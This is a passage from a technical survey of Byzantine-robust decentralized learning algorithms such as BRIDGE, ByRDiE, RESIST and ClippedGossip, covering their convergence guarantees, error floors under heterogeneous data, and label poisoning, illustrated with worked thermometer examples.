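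A larger T brings the nodes into closer agreement but requires more communication. In the five-node network, where one round of filtering leaves at most a third of the spread, T = 4 leaves at most 1/81 of it at the end of a subproblem, plus whatever the four gradient steps have added. But a sweep then takes 4d rounds instead of d. Yang and Bajwa observed this trade-off when they tested four values of T. Early progress was fastest with T = 1, but the differences between nodes were also largest. T = 4 kept the nodes close together throughout but was the slowest. They suggest starting with a large T and reducing it over the sweeps, but do not analyse this variant.

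### Compared with BRIDGE

With long inner loops, ByRDiE's guarantee is about the value of the risk, and the models converge as a result because F has only one minimiser. If the risk is λ-strongly convex, a model with excess risk ε can be up to √(2ε/λ) from w*. An excess risk of order 1/√N_eff therefore only bounds the distance to order N_eff^(−1/4), whereas the BRIDGE analysis gives a bound of order 1/√N_eff. In the thermometer example with 400 effective readings, a model with an excess risk of 0.05 could be wrong by 0.32 degrees, although the sampling error is typically 0.05 degrees.

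This gap arises because the proof compares risk values when it could compare derivatives. At the end of a long inner loop, the weighted average of the honest partial derivatives is zero, so ∂_k F is no larger than the sampling error of the gradient. By strong convexity, ε′ is then of order 1/N_eff. Combining this with the inequality for E_s gives ByRDiE the same order of statistical error as BRIDGE.

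Risk values do help to prove that the models stay bounded, which the BRIDGE analysis has to assume for vectors. The models with F(w) ≤ F(0) form a bounded set, and Yang and Bajwa argue by induction over the subproblems that the agreed models never leave it. The set actually has to be slightly larger, because a subproblem can raise the risk by up to ε′, but the inequality for E_s limits the total rise. Only one entry changes during an inner loop, and the direct argument for scalar models shows that this entry stays bounded.

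The main disadvantage of ByRDiE is that it needs many rounds of communication. The nodes cannot update the coordinates in parallel, because each partial derivative depends on the entries that have just changed. A linear classifier that Yang and colleagues trained on images of handwritten digits has d = 7,840, so one sweep with T = 1 takes 7,840 rounds. BRIDGE sends the same 7,840 numbers per node in one round. After R rounds, ByRDiE has completed R/d sweeps, so with step sizes of order 1/s its bound on disagreement is of order d√d/R, compared with √d/R for BRIDGE.

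The amount of computation in a sweep depends on the model. For a linear classifier, a node can store its current prediction for each sample and update it with little work when one coordinate changes, so a whole sweep need not take much more computation than one full gradient. In a deep neural network, a single partial derivative can take almost as much computation as the full gradient, and the 2019 *BRIDGE* paper gives this as a reason to avoid updating one coordinate at a time. For the convolutional network with 122,410 parameters that Yang and colleagues used in other experiments, a sweep could take as much computation as 122,410 full gradients at every node.

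## Fixed step sizes and non-convex losses

The convergence proof for BRIDGE needs step sizes that tend to zero and a strongly convex loss. Many people train with a fixed step size because it is faster, and the losses of deep neural networks are not convex. Without these two assumptions, weaker claims replace both exact agreement and convergence to w*.

### Agreement with a fixed step

Suppose four honest thermometers have average readings m_j of 19.9, 20.0, 20.1 and 20.2, and every node computes the exact average w̄ of the honest models before its gradient step. With a fixed step size ρ, each iteration multiplies the distance from w̄ to the overall average of 20.05 by 1 − ρ. This is called geometric or linear convergence. If the nodes start at 0, the algorithmic error falls below 0.05 degrees after 57 iterations with ρ = 0.1, and after about 400 with the shrinking steps ρ(t) = 1/(t + 2).

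The price is a permanent disagreement. Each node's distance from the average, w_j − w̄, tends to

ρ/(1 + ρ) · (m_j − 20.05).

The four models therefore stay spread over about 0.027 degrees for ρ = 0.1 and 0.003 degrees for ρ = 0.01. The disagreement vanishes only if all the m_j are equal.

An attacker can increase the disagreement, but it remains bounded. In the five-node network, one round of filtering reduces the spread D to at most a third of its previous value. If R is the range of the honest m_j, then D(t+1) ≤ D(t)/3 + ρ(D(t) + R), so the spread eventually stays below about ρR/(2/3 − ρ), or 0.053 degrees for ρ = 0.1.

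Full gradients are slow to compute on large data sets, so nodes often estimate them from a few random samples, which adds another residual error. Peng, Li and Ling (2023), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Stochastic Optimization with Stochastic Gradient Noise-Independent Learning Error*, study this error in DRSA, an earlier algorithm in which a neighbour's message affects a node only through the sign of the difference between their models. With a fixed step, DRSA converges geometrically, but its final error depends on the noise in the gradients. Shrinking the steps reduces the final error but slows convergence. Peng and colleagues avoid this trade-off by having each node store the latest gradient for every sample and use these to cancel most of the noise. The resulting algorithm converges geometrically with a fixed step, and its final error does not depend on the noise.

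### Two coupled inequalities

In the thermometer example, disagreement does not affect the average model, because all the losses have the same curvature. It does affect the average when two honest nodes have the risks ½w² and (3/2)(w − 1)², whose average f has its minimum at 0.75. If both nodes average their models exactly and then take a gradient step with ρ = 0.1, using the gradients at their own models before averaging, the models settle at 0.652 and 0.783. They differ by 0.13, and their average misses the optimum by 0.033. With ρ = 0.01, they settle at 0.739 and 0.754, and their average misses by 0.004. The average misses the optimum because the second gradient changes three times as fast as the first, so when the models differ, the mean of the two gradients no longer equals the gradient of f at the average model.

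Many recent proofs handle this with one inequality for the risk and one for the disagreement. Let E(t) be the excess risk f(w̄(t)) − min f at the average honest model, and let Ω(t) be the mean squared distance of the honest models from w̄(t). Liu, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Guaranteeing Both Consensus and Optimality in Decentralized Nonconvex Optimization*, derive an inequality for the risk in a network without attackers. If ρ ≤ 1/L′, where L′ is again the Lipschitz constant of the gradients, it implies

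E(t+1) ≤ E(t) − (ρ/2) ‖∇f(w̄(t))‖² + (L′²ρ/2) Ω(t).

The gradient step lowers the risk, but disagreement cancels part of the reduction. If f is λ-strongly convex, then ‖∇f‖² is at least 2λE, so the first two terms on the right sum to at most (1 − λρ)E(t).

For the disagreement, suppose that averaging reduces the root-mean-square distance from w̄ to at most a fraction q of its previous value. Then

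Ω(t+1) ≤ [q + 2L′²ρ²/(1 − q)] Ω(t) + [2ρ²/(1 − q)] H(t),

where H(t) measures how much the honest gradients differ at the same model w̄(t): it is their mean squared distance from their average. H(t) usually depends on how far w̄(t) is from the optimum, and this brings E(t) into the second inequality.

In the two-node example, λ = 2 for f, L′ = 3, q = 0 and H(t) = (3/2 − w̄(t))², which is at most 9/8 + 2E(t). With ρ = 0.1 the pair becomes

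E(t+1) ≤ 0.8 E(t) + 0.45 Ω(t)
Ω(t+1) ≤ 0.04 E(t) + 0.18 Ω(t) + 0.0225.

Treating both inequalities as equalities and solving for the fixed point gives Ω ≈ 0.031 and E ≈ 0.069. The gap between the bounds and these values is multiplied by about 0.83 at each iteration, so it shrinks slightly more slowly than the risk would without disagreement, where the factor is 0.8. At the fixed point, the bounds allow each model to be 0.18 from the average and the average to be 0.26 from the optimum. The true distances are 0.065 and 0.033, so the proof gives the right kind of behaviour but overestimates the distances.

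The constant 0.0225 comes from the difference between the two gradients at the optimum. If the honest risks were identical, the constant would be zero, and both E and Ω would tend to zero. The step size also has to be small enough for the pair of inequalities to have a solution. With ρ = 0.3, the coefficient of Ω(t) in the inequality for Ω is 1.62, so the bound grows without limit, although the actual models still converge.

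Byzantine nodes add further errors that depend on the filter. In *Screen Before You Fetch*, Rangwala, Azzedin and colleagues (2025) study filters that accept a neighbour's model if it lies within a set distance of the node's own. They assume that the honest gradients differ by at most a constant everywhere, so their disagreement inequality does not contain E and they can solve it first. An accepted false model can still shift the honest average by up to a distance β per round. If L bounds the gradients, this adds 4(Lβ + L′β²)/ρ to their bound on the average squared gradient. A smaller step makes this term larger, because the acceptance radius depends on the size of the model, not the step. The trimmed mean avoids this problem because any false value it keeps lies between honest ones, which get closer together as the step shrinks.

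### Weaker meanings of optimality

When the risk is strongly convex and the step size is fixed, the claim that w_j approaches w* weakens to the claim that w_j ends up in a neighbourhood of w*. Without strong convexity, there may be many minimisers, so the distance to w* may no longer be a useful measure.

The Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PŁ) condition allows a guarantee about the value of the risk instead. A function F satisfies it with constant λ > 0 if, for every w,

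½ ‖∇F(w)‖² ≥ λ (F(w) − min F).

The gradient can then be small only where the risk is nearly minimal, so gradient descent cannot get stuck elsewhere. Every λ-strongly convex function satisfies the condition, and so do some non-convex functions, such as F(p, q) = ½(q − sin p)² with λ = 1. This function reaches its minimum value of 0 everywhere on the curve q = sin p.

When F has a single minimiser, optimality at every node implies agreement, but in this example it does not. One honest node could settle at (0, 0) and another at (π, 0). Both would have the lowest possible risk, but they would never agree, and their average, (π/2, 0), would have a risk of ½. Agreement therefore needs its own proof even with unlimited data.

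For general smooth non-convex losses, the usual guarantee is only that the gradient becomes small. The gradient is zero at maxima and saddle points as well as at minima, and it can be small on a long gentle slope far from any of them. Most proofs also bound the gradient at an average model w̄ rather than at each node's model w_j. If the nodes' models are close to w̄, the result extends to them, since ‖∇f(w_j)‖ is at most ‖∇f(w̄)‖ + L′‖w_j − w̄‖, where L′ is a Lipschitz constant of ∇f. Taking several local gradient steps between messages makes both agreement and a small gradient harder to achieve, even without an attacker, because each node drifts towards a minimum of its own loss. Liu and colleagues note that earlier non-convex results for this case cover only the average model, which no node holds.

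The revised *BRIDGE* paper covers a narrower class of non-convex losses and reaches a stronger conclusion. Fang and colleagues assume that the risk is strongly convex in a region around each stationary point (where the gradient is zero). They prove in Theorem 3 that honest nodes that start close enough to such a point converge to it. For example, F(w) = ¼(w² − 1)² has minima at −1 and 1, and its second derivative is at least 0.92 for all w ≥ 0.8. If all honest nodes start between 0.9 and 1.1, the argument for strongly convex losses applies as long as the models stay in the strongly convex region, so the sampling error and the disagreement must be small compared with the region's size. The theorem does not apply if some nodes start near −1 and others near 1, and it does not guarantee that the nearby minimum is the lowest one.

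Fang and colleagues mention a more general non-convex analysis that appeared while their paper was under review, but they consider its main result too restrictive. Even in a fully connected network, the result limits the combined weight of the Byzantine nodes to 9.76 · 10⁻⁵. With equal weights, a network would need more than 10,000 nodes to allow one Byzantine node.

### RESIST and attacks on links

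RESIST, by Fang and colleagues, has guarantees for all three classes of loss and also for a different kind of attacker. In a man-in-the-middle attack, every node follows the protocol, but the attacker changes messages in transit. In each round, it may alter up to b incoming messages at every node, choosing different links each time. Over a long run it can attack every link in the network, so treating every attacked link as permanently faulty could leave no usable links.

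The algorithm repeats a block of J steps with a fixed step size ρ:

1. For J − 1 rounds, every node broadcasts its model and replaces it with the trimmed mean of the models it receives and its own.
2. Every node then takes one gradient step on its own data, without exchanging messages.

With J = 2, each gradient step follows a single filtering round, as in BRIDGE. A larger J brings the models closer together before each gradient step and saves computation when a gradient takes more resources than a message. The algorithm computes the gradient at the filtered model, but the analysis uses the gradient at the model from the start of the block, as BRIDGE does. The two gradients differ by at most L′ times the distance that filtering moved the model. This difference is of the same order as the disagreement error already in the proof, so it should affect only the constants.

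Tolerating attacks on links requires a better-connected network than tolerating attacks on nodes. BRIDGE's condition concerns the graphs left after removing the Byzantine nodes and b further links at each honest node. RESIST's condition is that every graph formed by keeping all M nodes and removing 2b incoming links at each has a source component of at least two nodes. A fully connected network satisfies RESIST's condition if M > 4b, whereas BRIDGE needs only M > 3b.

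An example with four fully connected nodes and b = 1 shows why. Suppose two nodes hold 0 and two hold 1. A node that holds 0 should receive 0, 1 and 1, but the attacker changes one of the 1s to 0. The node discards a 0 and the remaining 1, and stays at 0. The attacker does the reverse to the nodes that hold 1, so the nodes never agree. A single Byzantine node could not do this, because the attacker has to falsify messages from more than one sender.

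### RESIST on fixed data

Let f be the average empirical risk of all nodes, w_emp its minimiser, and v(s) the consensus model at the start of block s, with the usual mixing weights α for each coordinate. Fang and colleagues show that

v(s+1) = v(s) − ρ∇f(v(s)) + e₁(s) + e₂(s).

The error e₂ arises because the nodes disagree and each computes its gradient at its own model. The error e₁ arises because the filter and the attacker make the weights unequal, while f weights all nodes equally. The length of e₁ is at most ρC₀, where C₀ is the largest difference that unequal weights make to the gradient during the run, added up over the coordinates. If the four thermometers above have weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, their weighted average is 20.1 instead of 20.05, which contributes 0.05 to C₀.

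The proof for strongly convex losses collects 2d + 1 errors in one list: two measures of disagreement for each coordinate, and the distance from v to w_emp. The first kind of disagreement is measured from the weighted consensus value, the second from the equally weighted average. Each new list is at most a matrix times the old list plus a residual, as in the two-node example but with more entries. For a small enough step and a large enough J, repeated multiplication by this matrix shrinks the errors geometrically. The theorems for the other losses combine the same disagreement bounds with an inequality for the risk:

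| Theorem | Average risk f | Step size | Disagreement | Optimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | Strongly convex (as is each node's risk) | Fixed ρ | Falls geometrically to order ρ | v reaches a distance of at most C₀/λ plus order ρ from w_emp, geometrically |
| 6.4 | PŁ condition | Fixed ρ | Falls geometrically to order ρ | f(v) comes within order C₀ + ρ of its minimum, geometrically |
| 6.6 | Smooth non-convex | Proportional to 1/(s + 1)^(½+ε), with 0 < ε < ½ | Tends to zero | The smallest squared gradient in S blocks is of order S^(−½+ε) + C₀ |
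| 6.7 | Smooth non-convex | 1/√S for a run of S blocks | Falls to order 1/√S | The average squared gradient is of order 1/√S + C₀ |

In all four theorems, smaller steps reduce the disagreement but not C₀. Theorem 5.5 gives a second bound, of order C₀ + Δ, where Δ is the sum of the distances from w_emp to the nodes' own minimisers. If all nodes have the same risk, this bound is zero and convergence is exact even with a fixed step.

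Theorem 6.4 requires the PŁ condition only for f. Imposing it on each node's risk would not guarantee it for the average of the risks. Theorem 6.6 uses shrinking steps to restore exact agreement, but its optimality claim covers only the best block so far. The nodes cannot identify that block because none of them knows v or f.

The four theorems assume that all models stay in a bounded region, as BRIDGE's analysis does for vectors, and they require far more filtering than anyone could perform. For five fully connected nodes and b = 1, there are 6⁵ = 7,776 ways to remove two incoming links at each node, and the formula in Theorem 5.5 then requires J to exceed 10^46,000. This number is so large because the mixing bound is pessimistic, as it is for BRIDGE. A direct calculation for this network shows that one round of filtering leaves at most two thirds of the spread in each coordinate, whatever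 the attacker does, so ten rounds leave less than 2%.

The required J is always larger than 2, so none of these theorems covers the version with one filtering round per gradient step. Theorem 6.7 also requires S to exceed L′⁶(M · d · diameter)⁴, where the diameter is that of the bounded region. For 50 nodes and a linear digit classifier with d = 7,840, this is about 2 · 10²² gradient steps even if L′ and the diameter are both 1.

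### RESIST with independent samples

If all samples come independently from one distribution, the nodes' risks differ only by sampling error, so C₀ shrinks as N grows. Fang and colleagues bound C₀ by a term of order 1/√N_eff, up to dimension and logarithmic factors, where N_eff is the effective sample size. For strongly convex losses, Theorem 8.2 then bounds the distance between v and w* by a term of order 1/√N_eff + ρ with high probability. The statistical part of this error has the same rate as for BRIDGE.

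The theorem also states that as N tends to infinity, all nodes agree and converge to w* in probability, even though ρ stays fixed. The two statements are compatible because the first uses a bound with a term of order ρ that does not depend on the data, while the second uses the bound of order C₀ + Δ, which vanishes as the risks become identical. The thermometers' disagreement is about ρ(m_j − m̄), where m̄ is the average of the m_j, so it is of order ρ/√N, consistent with the second bound.

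Theorem 8.3 gives the corresponding result for PŁ losses. The value f(v) comes within order 1/√N_eff + ρ of the minimum statistical risk, and Fang and colleagues state that the ρ term remains even with infinite data. The term seems to come from the method of proof, which bounds each gradient by the distance to a minimiser, although a PŁ function can have many of them. One can instead compare the honest gradients with each other. Two honest gradients differ by at most L′ times the distance between the models plus σ_N, the largest difference between two honest gradients at the same model, which is of order 1/√N. Suppose one block of filtering leaves at most a fraction q of the spread in each coordinate, and let D be the sum of the spreads over all d coordinates. Then

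D(s+1) ≤ (q + dL′ρ) D(s) + dρσ_N.

If ρ is small enough that the factor in brackets is below one, the disagreement falls to order ρσ_N. As N grows, the disagreement vanishes even without convexity, and the remaining error in f(v) vanishes with it.

For general non-convex losses with shrinking steps, Theorem 8.4 bounds the smallest squared gradient by a term of order 1/√N_eff in the limit of many blocks, so the gradient itself may shrink as slowly as N_eff^(−1/4). A better rate follows from the inequality that Rangwala and colleagues use for the decrease of the risk, in which the gradient error is squared. Applying this inequality to RESIST replaces the term of order C₀ with 3C₀², which is of order 1/N_eff. With 10,000 effective samples, and ignoring constants, the bound on the squared gradient falls from 0.01 to 0.0001.

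### Attacks on nodes as a special case

A Byzantine node has the same effect on other nodes as an attacker who controls all its outgoing links. If at most b nodes are Byzantine, each honest node has at most b attacked incoming links, and the set of attacked links never changes. Fang and colleagues therefore include the Byzantine nodes in the link model and give them constant risks, whose gradients are zero. The honest nodes' rows of the mixing matrix then have zero weight on the Byzantine nodes, so the honest models evolve as if the Byzantine nodes were absent.

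A constant risk is not strongly convex, so for Theorem 5.5 one has to apply the argument only to the honest part of the matrix. The stricter network condition also carries over to the special case.

### REDGRAF and IOS

REDGRAF covers the case that RESIST's theorems leave out. Kuwaranancharoen and Sundaram (2023) present this framework in *On the Geometric Convergence of Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Optimization Algorithms*. It applies to algorithms that filter once and then take a fixed-size gradient step at the filtered model, and it includes the trimmed mean and several distance-based filters. For strongly convex risks, Kuwaranancharoen and Sundaram prove that all honest models converge geometrically to a ball containing the minimiser of the honest average risk, and that the nodes reach approximate agreement. Their analysis does not require bounded gradients or independent samples from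 a common distribution.

According to Fang and colleagues, the radius of the ball for the trimmed mean is proportional to the radius of the smallest ball containing all the honest nodes' own minimisers. If these minimisers coincide, the models converge to the common minimiser. But the theorem applies only under a condition that, in high dimensions, effectively requires the condition number L′/λ to be close to one.

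Such a restriction already arises in a simple version of the argument. The trimmed mean treats each coordinate separately, so filtering can multiply the largest distance from the optimum by up to √min(d, r), the same factor as for the mixed gradients in the BRIDGE proof. The gradient step has to offset this increase, and with the best fixed step size it multiplies the distance by at most (L′ − λ)/(L′ + λ). For 50 honest nodes and at least 50 coordinates, this is enough only if L′/λ is below about 1.33. RESIST avoids the restriction by following the consensus model v, which filtering does not move, but it needs many more filtering rounds to keep the nodes close to v.

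In *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Stochastic Optimization with Robust Aggregation Rules*, Wu, Chen and Ling (2022) use iterative outlier scissor (IOS), which filters whole models. Each node repeatedly computes a weighted average of the models it has received and discards the model farthest from that average, until the number discarded equals the number assumed to be Byzantine. The paper shows that many filters designed for servers, including the coordinate-wise median and Krum, can fail to bring the nodes to agreement even without Byzantine nodes. In the eight-node example with two groups at 0 and 1, for example, each group keeps its own value under both filters.

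Wu and colleagues identify two causes of a large final error. The filter's output may be far from any fixed weighted average of the honest models, and the weights may not be doubly stochastic, which gives some nodes' data more influence than others'. The second cause corresponds to C₀ in the RESIST analysis, and C₀ would be zero if the weights were doubly stochastic. IOS therefore starts with doubly stochastic weights and keeps them doubly stochastic as far as its filtering allows. Its guarantee covers non-convex losses and nodes with different data. However, as Fang and colleagues point out, it bounds only the average size of the gradient over the run, not any model's distance from an optimum.

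## When honest nodes hold different data

Thermometers in different rooms, or hospitals with different patients, sample from different distributions. The agreement proof for BRIDGE still applies, because it uses only the network condition and a bound on the gradients. The optimality proof does not, because it compares every honest node's risk with a single statistical risk F. Here each node j has its own statistical risk F_j with its own minimiser, so w* is undefined until we specify how to combine these risks.

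### Which average counts

Suppose two honest thermometers hang in rooms with true mean temperatures of 18 and 22 degrees. Weighting the two risks equally puts their joint minimum at 20 degrees. Weighting them by sample size puts it at 19 if the first node has 300 readings and the second has 100. Sample-size weighting makes sense if every reading should count equally, but a Byzantine node can report any sample size it likes. Most of the work discussed below therefore takes the equally weighted average of the honest risks, F̄ = (1/r) Σ F_j, as the target.

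The algorithm may produce a third set of weights that nobody chose. Suppose there is no attacker, and after each gradient step node 1 gives weight ¾ to its own model and ¼ to node 2's, while node 2 gives ½ to each. Mixing leaves the combination ⅔w₁ + ⅓w₂ unchanged, so only the gradient steps move it, towards ⅔m₁ + ⅓m₂, where m_j is again the average of node j's readings. Wu and colleagues derive this for quadratic costs and any fixed set of mixing weights. With shrinking steps the two nodes agree exactly, and as N grows their common value tends to 19.33. This is the optimum for weights of ⅔ and ⅓, and it differs from the equally weighted target by 0.67 degrees.

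### An error that more data do not reduce

Better mixing weights would remove that error, but an attacker can cause an error that no algorithm can avoid. Take ten fully connected nodes with b = 1. Nine of them appear to have readings around 20 degrees and the tenth around 23. If the tenth is faulty, the honest target is 20. If it is honest and one of the other nine is faulty, the target is (8 · 20 + 23)/9 = 20.33. As in the impossibility example for fixed costs, the eight nodes that are honest in both cases cannot tell the cases apart. They give the same answer in both, so it is wrong by at least 1/6 of a degree in one case.

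The sampling error of the honest average is about 0.033 degrees with 100 readings per node and about 0.0033 degrees with 10,000, but the 1/6 stays the same.

The same calculation works for M nodes of which b have their minimum at a distance D from the others. The two possible targets are bD/(M − b) apart, so the error is at least half of that. Let G² be the mean squared distance of the honest gradients from their average, which is the usual measure of heterogeneity. In the case where the b unusual nodes are honest, G² = b(M − 2b)D²/(M − b)². Eliminating D gives

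squared error ≥ ¼ · b/(M − 2b) · G².

For the ten thermometers, G² is 8/9 and b/(M − 2b) is 1/8, so the bound is 1/36, the square of 1/6. N does not appear in the bound.

Some papers measure heterogeneity by ξ, the largest distance between one honest gradient and the average, and their formulas look different only because of this choice. Here ξ = (M − 2b)D/(M − b), and the same bound becomes ¼ · (b/(M − 2b))² · ξ². An error floor proportional to the attackers' share times G² can therefore describe the same situation as one proportional to their share squared times ξ².

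### Matching bounds with a server

In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026) work out the floor for gradient descent with a trusted server and smooth risks that need not be convex. They describe the server's filter by a number κ such that the squared distance between the filter's output and the honest average is at most κ times the mean squared distance of the honest inputs from that average. No filter can have κ below b/(M − 2b), the factor in the bound above.

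They also allow heterogeneity to depend on the model. At every w, the mean squared distance of the honest gradients from their average may be as large as G² + B²‖∇F̄(w)‖². The second term is needed when the risks have different curvatures, because their gradients then differ more as w moves away from the optimum. The risks ½w² and (3/2)(w − 1)² from the two-node example with a fixed step size satisfy this condition with G² = 9/8 and B² = ½.

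Together, the two assumptions bound the squared error in the server's direction by κG² + κB²‖∇F̄‖². A sufficiently small step is certain to lower the risk if this error is shorter than the gradient itself, which holds as long as

‖∇F̄‖² > κG² / (1 − κB²).

Below that level, the attacker may be able to cancel the progress. Ruan and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient falls to this order and that no algorithm of this type can guarantee better. If the nodes estimate their gradients from a few random samples with variance σ², the floor gains a term κσ²/(1 − κB²). That term disappears if each node sends a running average of its gradients (momentum), but the heterogeneity term remains.

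The formula also limits how many attackers an algorithm can tolerate. It requires κB² < 1, and with the smallest possible κ this means b/M < 1/(2 + B²). For B² = ½ the attackers' share must stay below 40%, and for B² = 1 below a third.

### How sparse networks raise the floor

Without a server, honest nodes also have to pass information through the network, which gives attackers more opportunity to distort it. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* (He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2022) analyses a filter that discards no messages. Each node computes the difference between each neighbour's model and its own, shortens any difference longer than τ to length τ, and then averages as usual. A false message can therefore move a node by at most τ times the weight of the link it arrived on.

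The quantity δ_max is the largest share of weight that any honest node gives to Byzantine neighbours. The spectral gap γ measures how well the honest nodes mix. Without attackers, one round of averaging multiplies their distance from the common average by at most 1 − γ. He and colleagues prove that if δ_max is at most a small multiple of γ², the mean squared disagreement after T iterations is of order G²/(γ²T), which goes to zero as T grows, while the average squared gradient falls only to order δ_max G²/γ², however large T is.

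A rough calculation shows where this floor comes from. With step size η, each gradient step drives the honest models apart by about ηG. Mixing removes about a fraction γ of the disagreement per round, so the disagreement levels off near ηG/γ. False messages can move the honest average by up to about √δ_max times the disagreement, or √δ_max · ηG/γ per round. A gradient step moves the average by η times the gradient, so the attack has the same effect as a gradient error of about √δ_max · G/γ. Because η cancels, smaller steps improve agreement but not accuracy.

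He and colleagues also show that in a badly connected network, a single attacker can do damage that does not shrink as the network grows. In their example, one link joins two groups of n honest nodes, each fully connected internally, and a Byzantine node has one link to each group. The nodes' task is to compute the average of their values.

- In the first case every honest node holds 0, and the Byzantine node pretends to the first group that it leads to another group holding 1.
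- In the second case the second group really holds 1, and the Byzantine node pretends to lead to a group holding 0.

Either way, the first group has one link to a group of zeros and one to a group of ones, with no way to tell which is real. The correct average is 0 in one case and ½ in the other, so the first group's error is at least ¼ in one of them, even if n is a million. This proves that poor connections can magnify an attack, but not that 1/γ² is the right factor, which He et al. test only in experiments.

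Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024), in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, prove a sharper limit on the number of attackers. They measure how well connected the honest nodes are by the algebraic connectivity μ₂, the second-smallest eigenvalue of the matrix with each honest node's number of honest neighbours on the diagonal and −1 for every link between honest nodes. Suppose all links have equal weight, and let b be the largest number of Byzantine neighbours of any honest node. Then every algorithm fails on some network with μ₂ ≤ 2b, meaning that it does not bring the honest nodes closer to their original average. If r honest nodes are fully connected, μ₂ = r, so for a fully connected network the requirement μ₂ > 2b is the familiar M > 3b. The earlier example of eight honest nodes in two groups has μ₂ = 2, so it reaches the limit with one Byzantine neighbour per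 node.

This limit covers a whole class of networks, and some of them may tolerate more adversarial nodes. Gaucher and colleagues also give a clipping rule that works whenever μ₂ > 4b, which in a fully connected network means that fewer than a fifth of the nodes are adversarial. Each node compares its values with its neighbors' and shortens any difference longer than the 2b-th largest to that length. It is an open question whether a practical rule can close the gap between 4b and 2b.

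Write s = 4b/μ₂, and let γ now be the ratio of μ₂ to the largest eigenvalue. With enough mixing rounds between gradient steps, the floor for their rule is of order sG²/(γ(1 − s)). In a fully connected network γ = 1, and the floor has the same order as the lower bound if the attackers' share is well below a fifth. For sparse networks they prove no lower bound that contains the factor 1/γ, so the floor and the lower bound may not match there.

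Every round of mixing gives attackers another chance to shift the honest average. Gaucher and colleagues bound the total squared shift by 4s/(γ(1 − s)²) times the honest nodes' initial variance. For s = 0.2 and γ = 0.5 this factor is 2.5, so the bound allows the nodes to agree perfectly on a value further from their original average than they were at the start.

They object to two earlier algorithms. The guarantee for ClippedGossip requires a clipping length that nodes can compute only if they know which neighbours are honest, and the rule that He and colleagues use in practice has no proof. The guarantee for IOS, which discards whole outlying models, covers a smaller share of attackers as the network grows. By their calculation, IOS needs 8b√r ≤ μ₂, so even a fully connected network must have at least 64 honest nodes to tolerate one attacker. With the constants in Wu and colleagues' own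 theorems, it would need more than 9,200.

### Weak contraction and unequal weights

The last few results mix two kinds of harm that a filter can do. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*, separate them in one formula. The average squared gradient falls to order

(ρ²/(1 − λ − 4ρ)² + β²) · ξ².

Here ρ and λ are not the step size and the convexity constant of earlier sections. The symbols have these meanings:

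- Y is a matrix of fixed averaging weights that the filter approximates. Row j lists the weights on node j and its honest neighbours.
- ρ measures how good the approximation is. The filter's output at node j is at most ρ times as far from the weighted average in row j as the farthest honest input is.
- p lists the weights that the honest nodes have after infinitely many rounds of averaging with Y, so pᵀY = pᵀ.
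- λ measures how far one round is from that limit. It is the largest sum of absolute differences between a row of Y and p.
- β is the sum of |pᵢ − 1/r| over the honest nodes, the total departure from equal weights.
- ξ is the largest distance, at any model, between one honest gradient and the honest average.

The formula requires λ < 1 and ρ < (1 − λ)/4.

In the example of the two thermometers at 18 and 22 degrees, there is no attack, so ρ = 0 and only the second term remains. The rows of Y are (¾, ¼) and (½, ½), p is (⅔, ⅓), and β is ⅓. Each honest gradient differs from the average by 2, so ξ = 2 and βξ = 0.67, which equals the error found above.

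The first term comes from the same mechanism as ClippedGossip's floor. Gradient steps create disagreement, slow mixing lets it build up, and the filter turns part of it into a shift of the average. With ρ = 0.05 and λ = ⅓, the term is about 0.011ξ². With λ = 0.7 it is 0.25ξ², more than twenty times as large, although each node's filter is just as accurate.

More mixing rounds per gradient step, or more links, can reduce λ. More rounds with the same Y do nothing about β, because p already describes the result of infinitely many rounds. To reduce β one has to change the weights themselves. Peng and colleagues compare several filters in this way:

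| Filter | Order of ρ | Weights in Y |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | δ_max/(1 − 2δ_max) | Only the rows sum to one, so β can be positive |
| ClippedGossip | √(δ_max(1 − δ_max)) | Doubly stochastic, so β = 0 |
| IOS | δ_max/(1 − 3δ_max) | Doubly stochastic, so β = 0 |

When λ and δ_max are small, the floor is therefore of order δ_max²ξ² for IOS and δ_max ξ² for ClippedGossip. The trimmed mean also has a small ρ, but on an incomplete network the β² term may apply too. That term is small when the data are identically distributed, since ξ is then only sampling error. This is one reason the analysis of BRIDGE relies on a common distribution.

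Wu and colleagues derive a floor for stochastic gradients in which the same two causes appear as ρ²r + χ², where χ² is the mean squared deviation of Y's column sums from 1. For the two thermometers, the column sums are 1.25 and 0.75, so χ² = 1/16. The extra factor r makes their first term grow with the network.

### Why a plain average survives poisoned labels

Peng and colleagues developed their formula to compare filters with having no filter at all. In a label poisoning attack, some nodes hold training samples with wrong labels but otherwise follow the protocol. A user might mark harmful posts as safe, for example, and train on them honestly. Suppose all nodes use doubly stochastic weights and average everything they receive. The average of all M models then moves by the average of all M gradients. If a share δ = b/M of the nodes is poisoned, this differs from the honest average gradient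 by

δ · (average poisoned gradient − average honest gradient).

If no poisoned gradient is further than A from the honest average, the squared error is of order δ²A² in any connected network.

This would fail against a Byzantine node that keeps sending one fixed value, because that node's influence does not weaken as the step size shrinks. A poisoned node averages its neighbours' models as honest nodes do and influences them only through its gradient, which the step size scales down along with the honest gradients. If nine of ten thermometers average 20 degrees and the tenth has false readings that average 50, plain averaging gives 23. The gap between the false and honest averages is A = 30 degrees, the false share is δ = 1/10, and the error is exactly δA = 3 degrees.

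The argument works only if A is finite. False thermometer readings could be arbitrarily large, but a false class label must still come from a fixed list of classes. For softmax regression, a standard linear classifier, the gradient is bounded for any choice of labels, and changing the labels does not change the curvature of the loss.

Plain averaging can even be more accurate than a filter. When the nodes hold very different data, A and ξ are of the same order. The best floor for filters such as the trimmed mean and IOS is then of order δ_max²ξ², compared with δ²ξ² for the plain average. This lower bound covers filters that return the common honest value whenever the honest inputs are identical and in the majority, which excludes ClippedGossip. Suppose nine honest nodes form a line and one poisoned node has a link to each of them. Each end node counts three models, including its own, and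 one of them is poisoned. So δ_max = 1/3 while δ = 1/10, and the floors are of order ξ²/9 for these filters and ξ²/100 for the plain average. The honest line also mixes so slowly that λ exceeds one, so the upper bound for filters does not apply.

With identically distributed data, the comparison reverses because ξ shrinks while A does not. Anyone who removes the filter also has to be sure that no node will ever do anything worse than train on bad labels.

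### Redundant costs

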